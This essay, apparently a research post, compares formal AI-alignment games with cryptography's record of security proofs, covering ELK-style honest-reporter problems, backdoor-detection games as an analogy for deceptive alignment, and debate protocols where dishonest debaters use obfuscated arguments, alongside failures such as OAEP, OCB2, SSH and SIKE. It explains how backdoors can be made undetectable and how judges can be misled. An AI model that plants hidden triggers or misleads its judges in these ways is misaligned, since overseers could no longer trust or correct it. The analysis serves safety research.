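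*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a strategy of this type. The predictor must state in ordinary language which latent facts it relies on, and training rewards those statements only if they help it predict. The format distinguishes claims about the world from reports of what somebody would say, in a direct attempt to separate the honest reporter from the human simulator. The paper presents this as a partial answer, since the method covers only beliefs that a model can put into words.

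Friedl and his co-authors also assume that the AI and the humans share the same variables. This sets aside ontology mismatch, where the AI's model has no parts that match human concepts. In the SmartVault, by contrast, the predictor and the human had different variables. It is unclear what an honest answer to a question about a variable the agent does not have would be.

This omission doesn't weaken the impossibility result. If anything, it makes the result more worrying, because a simulator can appear even when humans and AI share every concept. The omission matters much more for the positive theorem, since "the most probable value of Y" means nothing to an agent that doesn't represent Y. That theorem and Theorem 5.1 also assume that the agent's answers affect only its score, which is not true of an AI that runs a vault.

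Theorem 5.2 thus confirms ARC's first counterexample but adds little to it, since the central idea was already in the observation that h(x) = z(x) throughout training. The definitions are more useful, because a builder can use them to identify which assumption to break.

### Backdoors and the random trigger

ARC's own attempt at a formal game is in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which uses backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well while its inputs contain signs that it is in training, and badly once those signs disappear. A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its behaviour on a secret input, called the trigger, and almost nowhere else.

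In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, who had helped to invent semantic security forty years earlier, and three co-authors had shown how to plant backdoors that no feasible inspection of a model can reveal. ARC's researchers therefore gave the defender an easier job, which is to look at one input at a time and recognise the trigger when it arrives:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution over inputs and a function f, with outputs 0 and 1, from an agreed class.
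2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but the chance that it differs at a random input may be at most ε.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender, who can read the whole function, must say which pair it is.

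A class of functions is defendable if some method wins this game with high probability. Defense is possible because the trigger is drawn at random in step 2. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick a point where they differ, and the defender would generally have no way to tell which function was the original.

The order of the steps also matters. For example, if the functions are those that output 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who saw x* before choosing f could choose an f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, the accompanying input would be random and unrelated to the one where the function outputs 1, so the defender could only guess.

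Under these rules and with no limit on computing time, the defender's chances depend on the variety of functions in the class, as measured by its VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s, and it also determines how many examples a learner needs. Christiano and his co-authors proved that the defender's best possible confidence is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − Θ(dε), where Θ hides a constant factor.

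The defender wins by relearning the function. It draws about 1/(5ε) random examples from the function it received, learns a new function from them, and records the new function's prediction for the suspicious input. A sample this small will usually miss every input on which f and f* differ, so the new function approximates f even if the defender received f*. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and flags the function it received if that function's output disagrees with the vote. The failure rate is provably at most about 15dε. For d = 100 and ε = one in a million, this bound is 0.15%.

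This defence may take exponential time. It becomes fast for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn, but a fast defence does not always require learning. A decision tree, for example, checks one bit of the input after another until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If f and f* are trees that disagree at the trigger, they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. Such disagreements must be rare, so at least one of those leaves must lie deep in its tree.

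Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and ε = 2⁻⁶⁰. The depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 60. In the original tree, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. A defender who rejects every input that reaches such a leaf will almost never be wrong.

The class of all reasonably small circuits, which can express roughly what neural networks can, has no fast defence if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The attacker needs indistinguishability obfuscation and a pseudorandom function whose key can be "punctured". A punctured key computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input, where the true value looks like a random bit to anyone who has only that key. The attacker uses an obfuscated program for the pseudorandom function as f. After receiving x*, it builds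 f* from a key punctured at x* and a hard-coded wrong answer for that input, then obfuscates the result.

The proof uses a third program that contains the punctured key and the right answer. This program behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscator hides the difference between them. It differs from f* in a single bit, and nobody who holds only the punctured key can tell the right bit from the wrong one. No efficient defender can therefore do noticeably better than guessing. Like the proof by Barak and his co-authors about obfuscators, this result rules out every efficient method.

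It is less clear how much of this applies to deceptive alignment. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the game treats the training process as an adversary. An adversary without constraints always wins, and any particular constraint may be unrealistic. One such constraint is that the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Relearning works by avoiding a random trigger, but a model trained afresh might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC concluded that its best defence was probably exploiting this flaw in the analogy.

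The negative result also only partly matches how real models are trained. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce punctured keys, although ARC takes the threat of obfuscation seriously because trained networks are hard to read. Real developers can watch the whole training process, and a defender with comparable access in the formal game would have K and could easily find the backdoor. ARC suggested new versions of the game that give the defender a record of the attacker's computation.

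The researchers were most interested in defences like the depth check, which look at how a function computes its answer, but they had few examples. One proposed check for Boolean formulas was to look for gates that receive a combination of inputs that would be rare for random data. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every combination at every gate has a probability of at least 1/8, so this check doesn't detect the backdoor. This was still an exchange between a builder and a breaker, but the formal game's exact rules made Read's counterexample indisputable.

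### Debate as a proof system

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who rewards the more truthful and useful side. The hope is that judging a debate is much easier than answering the question. The original proposal included a theorem about debate, and experiments with people later exposed a weakness in debate's assumptions.

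Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, claims that a computation of a trillion steps ends in "yes" and states what the machine's memory contains halfway through. Bob, the opponent, picks the half he says contains an error, Alice divides that half in two, and after about 40 rounds the judge has a single step to check. With perfect play on both sides, an honest debater wins. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is far larger than the class the judge could solve alone. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge needs to inspect only a few bits of the transcript, a number that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

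The definition limits the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. In the example, Bob has to know which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported debates on physics questions in which both the debaters and the judges were human. They stopped several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguity, by changing the rules, but they could not stop obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which neither side can locate the flaw.

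Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test proves that the number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that one of the first two claims is false but cannot say which without making progress on factoring the number. If the debate continues into smaller and smaller ranges, nearly every claim the judge checks will be true.

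Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool anybody, since the judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics debates worried them more. To defend a false answer there, a debater repeatedly asserts relevant claims that each have about an even chance of being true. Soon the argument contains enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could invalidate them. In two examples, less than half of the honest argument took about 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

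They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can reliably establish only what they could have written out in full for the judge to check. In complexity theory terms, debate could reliably settle only problems in the class MA, rather than PSPACE as hoped. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play might be infeasible. The experiments showed that ordinary people, arguing about icebergs and balls on strings, could create this situation for every physics question in the study.

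### A repair and its price

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks a claim into q smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one of them to continue with and must say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She earns points if Bob's next estimates contradict his previous ones in the direction she predicted. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

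If Alice divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims that each is empty, Bob can answer that exactly one claim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice cannot find the factor either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 1/10. If she repeats the trick, the error falls to 1/100, so she loses the debate by obfuscating.

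But a dishonest Bob can use the same answer against a true argument. If all ten claims are correct, he can cast a little doubt on each and deny the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies favour a drug, and two thirds of them do. Bob must discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn it, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies favour the drug, he needs to discredit only one of the 50, so ρ = 50.

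Under the paper's main theorem, an honest Alice who can answer every subquestion and has a stable argument expects a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost all questions, where d is the depth of the debate. If she is dishonest, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can limit her average payoff to that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. However, the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q, the number of subclaims, is ten.

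With this repair, Alice also loses when her argument is correct but fragile, such as a long mathematical proof in which one wrong step invalidates the whole argument. The paper suggests using a proof checker for those. Barnes and Christiano had already written that debate might be trustworthy only for arguments that are small, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. The theorem quantifies "robust enough". An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found the error and corrected the definition.

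*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind that holds for each individual question. In the July 2026 version of their own paper, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors still believed that such a guarantee could hold only on average over many questions, a belief that four of them had overturned by October. In the new protocol, Bob can either win the debate by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile, or pick one of her claims at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, to examine further. If Alice is lying, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim at each level. For arguments three levels deep with 99 claims at each step and ρ = 4, this means about 4³ = 64 debates for each expected success, compared with 970,299 claims in the full argument. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

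Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions. Cleverer rules alone will therefore not help, and further progress requires assumptions about how people judge. The obfuscated arguments of 2020 had shown only that one set of rules failed.

The definitions still omit most of what happens in training. For prover-estimator debate, the proof constructs Bob using a version of gradient descent that can't be run in practice, because each step needs the true answers. It shows that a good Bob exists, but not whether training would find him. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also points out that an honest debater may still reveal information it should have kept private.

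In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) define a form of debate in which the debaters do not know in advance how the judge decides and must learn this from the verdicts. In some cases, cooperating debaters learn to give the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but opposing debaters never do. Wrong verdicts can also add surprisingly many mistakes. For every d above 1, there are problems that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but if the judge errs in k debates, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels lead to only slightly more than k mistakes when k is large.

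## How cryptographic schemes with security proofs fared in use

The games that alignment researchers have defined are too new to have a track record. Cryptographic schemes with security proofs have been in everyday use since the 1990s, so attackers have had time to find what the proofs missed. Some proofs contained errors. Others were correct but described a simpler system than the one people ran, relied on an idealised component, or assumed that a problem was harder than it turned out to be.

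### Errors that nobody noticed

In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, which adds the randomness that plain RSA needs to survive the chosen-plaintext game. The sender adds a block of zeros to the message x, picks a random string r, and computes:

s = G(r) XOR (x followed by the zeros)

t = H(s) XOR r

G and H are hash functions, public functions whose outputs look random. The sender then applies a trapdoor function f, such as RSA, to s and t together. The recipient reverses f to get s and t, recovers r as H(s) XOR t, and computes G(r) XOR s to get the message. If the zeros are missing, the recipient rejects the ciphertext.

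The zeros are meant to stop chosen-ciphertext attacks. Someone who makes up a ciphertext without computing G(r) has one chance in 2ᵏ of producing k zeros. Anyone who submits a valid ciphertext must therefore have built it from a message they already knew, so they learn nothing from its decryption. Bellare and Rogaway proved a version of this claim. Cryptographers took their result as proof that OAEP resists even an attacker who keeps requesting decryptions after seeing the target ciphertext, and OAEP with RSA became an industry standard.

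Shoup showed in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) that no such proof had ever appeared. The original argument overlooked that whoever encrypted the target ciphertext had already computed G for its random string, r*. An attacker who could alter the target but keep r* would have a new, valid ciphertext without computing G, and its decryption would reveal the target message. The reduction cannot answer a request to decrypt this new ciphertext without having r*. If it had r* and the matching s*, it would already have the answer it was supposed to extract from the attacker. The original argument works only if the attacker makes all decryption requests before seeing the target.

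Shoup then argued much as ARC's breaker does, from a hypothetical counterexample. He described a trapdoor function that lets anyone flip chosen bits of the hidden input, which is enough to break OAEP. Nobody knew whether such functions exist, but Shoup proved that they do in an artificial world where everyone can consult a certain oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions. Any reduction that uses only the inputs and outputs of the attacker and f would also work in that world, so no reduction of this standard type can prove OAEP secure for every trapdoor function.

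RSA-OAEP survived "essentially by accident", in Shoup's phrase. RSA's algebra allows a different proof, which he sketched for one version of RSA and other cryptographers soon extended to the rest. But this proof guarantees little at practical key sizes, as Boldyreva (2009) noted in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*. Shoup's own repair, OAEP+, replaces the zeros with a hash of r and x, so an altered message fails the check. OAEP+ has a complete proof, but with a similar numerical weakness. The reduction pairs each input the attacker gave to G with each input it gave to H, and tests every pair. If the attacker gave 2⁵⁰ inputs to each, the reduction needs 2¹⁰⁰ tests, whereas factoring a 1,024-bit RSA key takes roughly 2⁸⁰ steps. An attack of this size would not contradict the assumption that RSA is hard, so the theorem does not rule it out.

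Rogaway, who did much to promote exact definitions, designed OCB2 in 2004 as a fast way to encrypt messages and detect tampering at once. It had a security proof and became an international standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one suitable message can forge another that the recipient will accept as genuine. By mid-November of that year, Iwata (2018) had built on this and on an attack by Bertram Poettering to recover encrypted messages, as described in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*.

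Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) traced OCB2's failure to its component XEX*. A theorem guarantees XEX*'s security only if the surrounding scheme follows certain restrictions on its use, and OCB2 did not always follow them. Each part of the security argument looked sound, but the parts were combined incorrectly. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein called the story "terrifying" (Bernstein, 2018). He thought the later version, OCB3, seemed safe and noted that Rogaway had recommended it for years.

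The gap in OAEP's proof went unnoticed for about seven years and the one in OCB2's for about fourteen, even though cryptographers build reputations by finding such mistakes. If a builder in ARC's game produced a long proof of safety, its readers would need to be at least as careful. Computer-checked proofs would have caught both errors, since a proof checker rejects missing steps and theorems applied outside their conditions, but they would not have helped with SSH.

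### The SSH that the proof left out

Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers. In 2002 Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre analysed the part that encrypts its traffic. They found that the official version was insecure by strict theoretical standards, and proved that several small modifications would fix it. In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, presented attacks that recovered pieces of the original text. The attacks worked on the version in use, and would also have worked on a straightforward implementation of one of the modified versions that had been proved secure.

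The trouble came from a 32-bit number at the start of each packet that gave the packet's length. SSH encrypted this number so that eavesdroppers could not see where packets began. The receiving server therefore had to decrypt it first to know how much data to wait for, and could check the packet for tampering only after the rest had arrived. This made the server's waiting time depend on decrypted text. An attacker on the network who could influence which text the server read as a length could deliver data in small pieces, see when the server stopped waiting, and learn something about that text.

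None of this could happen in the 2002 model, where decryption was a single operation that took a complete ciphertext and returned either a message or one standard error. The model had no length field. The proof was correct for that system, but no real SSH server could work that way, because a server needs a packet's length to determine whether the packet is complete.

The attacks were limited in practice. Against OpenSSH, the program used by more than 80% of SSH servers, one attack recovered 14 bits of text with a probability of 1 in 16,384, and another recovered 32 bits with a probability of 1 in 262,144. A failed attempt cut the connection. The researchers saw several 14-bit successes against an unmodified server, but in the time they had, the 32-bit attack worked only after they altered the server to improve the odds. The odds were this low because OpenSSH happened to reject implausible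 lengths, a check intended to stop attackers from tying up its memory. Without that check, the 32-bit attack would have succeeded every time.

Three other modifications of SSH, with security proofs from 2002, resisted the attacks. Albrecht and colleagues pointed out that this did not prove them secure against attacks of this kind, and asked how anyone could know that a change had really fixed SSH. A year later, Paterson and Watson (2010) partly answered this question in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, where they built a model that included the length field and proved one of the three modifications secure in it. Internet scans for *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues) found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable in late 2015.

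This failure is the most worrying one for alignment. Experts in both proofs and protocols had studied SSH closely, with its full specification public, and still left out a feature that mattered. Nobody has a comparable specification for what happens inside a trained network.

### The random oracle

The proofs for OAEP and its relatives treat the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised box that everyone, including the attacker, can query and that answers each new query with fresh random bits. A real hash function is a short public program, not a random oracle, but the assumption is convenient. Many of the fastest schemes in use have proofs only in this model.

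In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi proved that a signature scheme can be secure in the random oracle model yet insecure with every real hash function. They took a secure scheme and added a rule. Before signing a message, the signer checks whether the message is a program that correctly predicts the hash function's output on that same message, and if it is, the signer reveals the secret key. The rule is harmless with a true random oracle, because no program written in advance can predict the oracle's random output. With a real hash function, the attacker can submit the function's own code and get the key. Like the proof that general obfuscation is impossible, this construction depends on the difference between having a program's code and only being able to query it.

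Many cryptographers regarded the result as a curiosity because no engineer would include such a rule. For 27 years the known failures were schemes designed to fail. Then *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presented an attack on a standard type of proof system used in practice.

Such a system lets one computer convince another that it ran a program correctly, without the second repeating the work. In the interactive version, the prover commits to some values, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover must answer it. A cheating prover would have to guess the challenge in advance. In 1986, the Fiat-Shamir method replaced the verifier's challenges with hashes of everything the prover has sent so far. If the hash function behaves like a random oracle, the prover still can't predict the challenge.

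The 2025 attack uses programs that compute the hash function. Such a program can compute its challenge in advance and set its values to match. For every hash function, the researchers constructed a program for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false statement about the program's output. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it behaves identically but the verifier accepts a proof of whatever output the attacker chooses. A user who knows only what a program does therefore cannot tell whether a proof about it is trustworthy.

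Opinions differ on how much this matters. Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), treats it as a case of ideal models making people confident in insecure schemes. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, says the situations are still "highly contrived" and does not expect real-world breaks, but agrees that the result rules out a general proof of security for the method. The main attack requires the attacker to choose the program, but a blockchain that accepts proofs about programs from strangers would ordinarily allow this.

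ARC's critics object that its tidy Bayes nets are contrived, as cryptographers objected to the rule that reveals the key. The history of the random oracle model gives ARC some support, because a contrived counterexample did eventually lead to a failure in a standard design. But that took a generation, and most schemes with proofs in the model remain unbroken so far.

### When the hard problem gets easier

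If the problem behind a reduction becomes easier, the proof stays valid but the scheme becomes weaker. For RSA, the public measure of difficulty is a list of challenge numbers to factor. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

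The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The algorithm was still the number field sieve, whose running time for a number N grows roughly as:

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, 896 bits takes nearly seven times as much work as 829 bits. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the actual work for 896 bits at ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A 1,024-bit key, which some old systems still use, would need about 30 times as much, or 900 GPU-years. Weis considers such keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs. The 2,048-bit keys now common would need about 35 billion times as much work as 896 bits, or a trillion GPU-years. Cryptographers had chosen that length to leave a wide margin for this kind of progress.

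The formula applies only to the sieve. In November 2026, AI-written papers from Google Research proved the sieve's running time without the unproved assumptions that the result had previously needed, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). This does not rule out a faster algorithm.

The secret discoveries behind the NSA's advisory may include an attack on a scheme with a security proof. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.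 Both AI companies now plan to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

According to the companies, the weaknesses have always existed. Cryptographers base many schemes on a few well-studied problems, so one discovery can undermine many schemes at once. ARC hopes to rely on a strategy after some years of failed attempts to break it. This plan has a further weakness, because the most capable attackers may be AI systems that did not exist when those attempts were made.

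### An argument about the word "proof"

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes anticipated much of this criticism in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which they first circulated in 2004. They objected to the field's name because "proof" suggests the certainty of a theorem about numbers, while a security proof depends on a model, a hardness assumption and a numerical bound that may be too weak to matter. They preferred the term "reductionist arguments". One of their main examples was OAEP, whose prominent security proof had contained an unnoticed error for years. They thought this showed that people were trusting such proofs without reading them closely.

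Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), arguing that Koblitz and Menezes had blamed the theory for other people's misreadings of it. A theorem that relies on an assumption, he argued, guarantees security only when that assumption holds. He added that a faulty proof is a reason to demand better proofs, and that when a scheme has no definition and no proof, users have only the designer's intuition to rely on.

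The two sides swapped roles on the random oracle. Koblitz and Menezes trusted the model, partly because leading theorists had tried to discredit it and found only an unnatural example. Goldreich, who had helped construct that example, thought the model useful at most as a sanity check and wanted cryptographers to stop relying on it. The 2025 attack considerably weakens Koblitz and Menezes's argument, because the scheme it broke was in use for reasons unrelated to the random oracle debate.

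Elsewhere the critics describe more accurately how people behave. Standards bodies adopted OAEP and OCB2 largely on the strength of their proofs, and neither proof got the careful reading that Goldreich expects. But his defence of proofs explains, as their criticism does not, why researchers understood each failure so quickly once they had found it. Shoup could point to the exact step that was missing, and Paterson and Watson knew which feature of SSH to add to the model. Without a written proof, they would have had to search much longer for the cause.

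Nobody has figures comparing how often schemes with and without security proofs fail. Breaking a standard leads to a paper and often news coverage, while a scheme that works for twenty years produces no publication. The known failures also come mostly from popular schemes, because those attract attackers, and an obscure scheme may have survived only because nobody tried to break it. The cases here show that proofs can fail in several ways, but not how much a proof lowers the risk.

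In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers that assesses reported breaks, urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic had reported some of its failures, including that it found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme and no better quantum attack on lattice schemes without extra algebraic structure. CIRG counted these results as meaningful evidence for the security of the schemes without that structure. A breaker in ARC's game who gives up could supply the same kind of evidence by recording which counterexamples failed and how long the search lasted.

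## Defending against quantum computers before they exist

Cryptographers have spent three decades preparing for attacks by quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, which would break RSA. A variant of his method would break elliptic-curve cryptography. No quantum computer has yet been large enough to attack a real key, so this preparation is the closest precedent for ARC's attempt to reason about AI systems that do not exist yet.

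### Shor's attack on paper

To factor a number N, Shor's method picks another number g and considers the remainders that g, g², g³ and so on leave when divided by N. These remainders eventually repeat. For N = 77 and g = 12 they are 12, 67, 34, 23, 45, 1, then 12 again, so the period is 6. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 34, and 34² leaves a remainder of 1. So 34² − 1 = 33 × 35 is a multiple of 77, although neither 33 nor 35 is. Each must therefore share a factor with 77, and a fast method known since antiquity finds these factors, 11 and 7. If the period is odd, or the halfway remainder is N − 1, Shor's method starts again with a different g.

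The hard part is finding the period when N has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, whose joint state can combine many strings of bits. It can prepare a combination of a huge range of exponents and compute the remainder for all of them together. Shor's algorithm then applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes most outcomes cancel and leaves those that reveal the period. Without this step, reading the result would give only one random remainder, which is useless. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) describes a version that needs about 0.3n³ of the most resource-intensive operations for an n-bit number, or 2.6 billion for a 2,048-bit key.

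Shor could work this out without a quantum computer because physics provides a mathematical model of one. The state of n qubits is a list of 2ⁿ complex numbers, one for each string of n bits. Every operation multiplies this list by a matrix of a known kind, and a measurement returns each string with a probability equal to the squared size of its number. Physicists had tested these rules for decades on small systems. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) states the attack as a formal theorem in a language for computer-checked proofs, with an explicit chance of success and a specific amount of hardware.

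Sceptics objected that real qubits are noisy and that errors would pile up long before the computation finished. This was a serious objection, of the kind that ARC's builder may raise at the fifth step. Over the next few years, Shor and others answered it with error-correcting codes, and theorists proved that a computation can be arbitrarily long if the error rate of each operation stays below a certain threshold. After that, a defender could dismiss the attack only by arguing that engineers would never reach the threshold.

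### Which proofs survived

Cryptographers could keep their security games and change only the attacker, from any efficient program to any efficient quantum algorithm. The new definition includes all the old attackers, since a quantum computer can run ordinary programs. Quantum attackers still have limits. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that searches 2ⁿ keys in about 2^(n/2) steps, and other researchers proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better if it can only test keys one by one. Finding a 256-bit key this way would therefore still take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

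Some older proofs needed almost no change to cover quantum attackers. The one-time pad's proof puts no limit on the enemy's computing power, so it still holds. The reduction for the randomised encryption scheme also carries over, because the program D runs the attacker A once from start to finish, exchanges ordinary messages with it and uses only its final guess. If A is a quantum algorithm, D becomes one too, and the inequality stays the same. The reduction does need a stronger hardness assumption, since F_k must now look random to quantum computers as well.

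Other proofs depended on operations that are possible on an ordinary program but not on a quantum one. Many proofs about signature and identification schemes rewind the attacker. The reduction lets the attacker answer one challenge, returns it to an earlier state and gives it another challenge. The two answers together reveal the solution to the hard problem. Rewinding an ordinary program requires only a saved copy of its memory, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and reading the attacker's first answer may disturb its state. In 2006 John Watrous found a way to rewind quantum attackers for many zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

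The random oracle caused similar trouble. The proof of OAEP+ relies on listing every input the attacker gives the hash functions. A quantum attacker can run a public hash function on a combination of all inputs, so there is no definite input to list. In 2011 Dan Boneh and five co-authors constructed a scheme that is secure if attackers query the oracle in the ordinary way but insecure if they can make quantum queries. Mark Zhandry found a method for recording quantum queries in 2018, and cryptographers have used it to rebuild many proofs, all without a quantum attacker to experiment on.

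### The search for replacements

New proofs could not protect RSA, because a quantum computer would easily solve the problem its security depends on. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to submit new methods for agreeing on secret keys and signing messages. According to Inside Quantum Technology, there were 69 proposals, of which seven became finalists. Anyone could read the designs and try to break them.

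| Date | Stage | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists, 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | First winners | 4 chosen, 4 others sent to a fourth round |
| August 2024 | First standards | 3 |
| March 2025 | Fourth-round winner | 1 |

The 2024 standards are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes them efficient, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Falcon, the remaining winner of 2022, also uses structured lattices and was to be standardized later as FN-DSA. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. It had meanwhile opened another contest for signatures, mainly to find a practical scheme that did not depend on lattices. That contest began in 2023 with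 40 candidates, including HAWK, the scheme that an Anthropic model later weakened.

### SIKE and Rainbow

Two of the most prominent candidates collapsed in 2022. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 and one of the seven finalists, went first. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables, and its secret key includes a hidden subspace, a set of inputs on which all the equations give zero. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens found a way to search for a member of this subspace. For any input x, the expression

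P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y)

is linear in y, and linear equations are easy to solve. If x is a lucky guess, some hidden vector makes this expression zero. In the smallest version of Rainbow from the second round, about one guess in 15 is lucky. The linear equations then eliminate 64 of the 96 variables, and the quadratic equations that remain are few enough to solve. Testing a guess took 3 hours and 32 minutes on a laptop, so the whole attack took 53 hours on average.

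The Rainbow team had already enlarged this version for the third round, and Beullens estimated that breaking the enlarged version would take about 2⁸ times as much work, or a year and a half on the same laptop. Its designers had needed it to hold out for far longer. The estimated number of operations in the best attack on it fell from 2¹²⁷ to 2⁶⁹.

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, was broken in July 2022. It developed from a 2011 design called SIDH, and its secret is a map between two elliptic curves. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) lists the best earlier general attacks as taking about p^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer and p^(1/6) on a quantum one, where p is a prime that sets the scheme's size. For the smallest version, p has 434 bits, so these formulas give roughly 2¹⁰⁸ and 2⁷² steps. NIST sent SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July. On 30 July,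 *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a post to NIST's mailing list, reported that Castryck and Decru had broken the smallest version in 62 minutes on one processor core. The largest version took 20 hours and 37 minutes.

SIKE's users each had to publish where their secret map sends certain points, so that both could arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru recovered the map from this extra information, using a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. Finding a map from the two curves alone still looks hard. David Jao, a co-inventor of SIDH, mentioned on the list that starting from a random curve might repair the scheme, but warned that "attacks always get better, never worse". Eleven days later, *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time* (Robert, 2022) showed that a random starting curve does not help.

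Neither attack needed a quantum computer. The model of quantum computers was sound, and the security definitions also covered attackers with ordinary computers, but the new hardness assumptions were false. Anyone who had replaced RSA with SIKE alone would have avoided an attack that was still some years away but become vulnerable to one that a single processor core could carry out. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker would have to break both.

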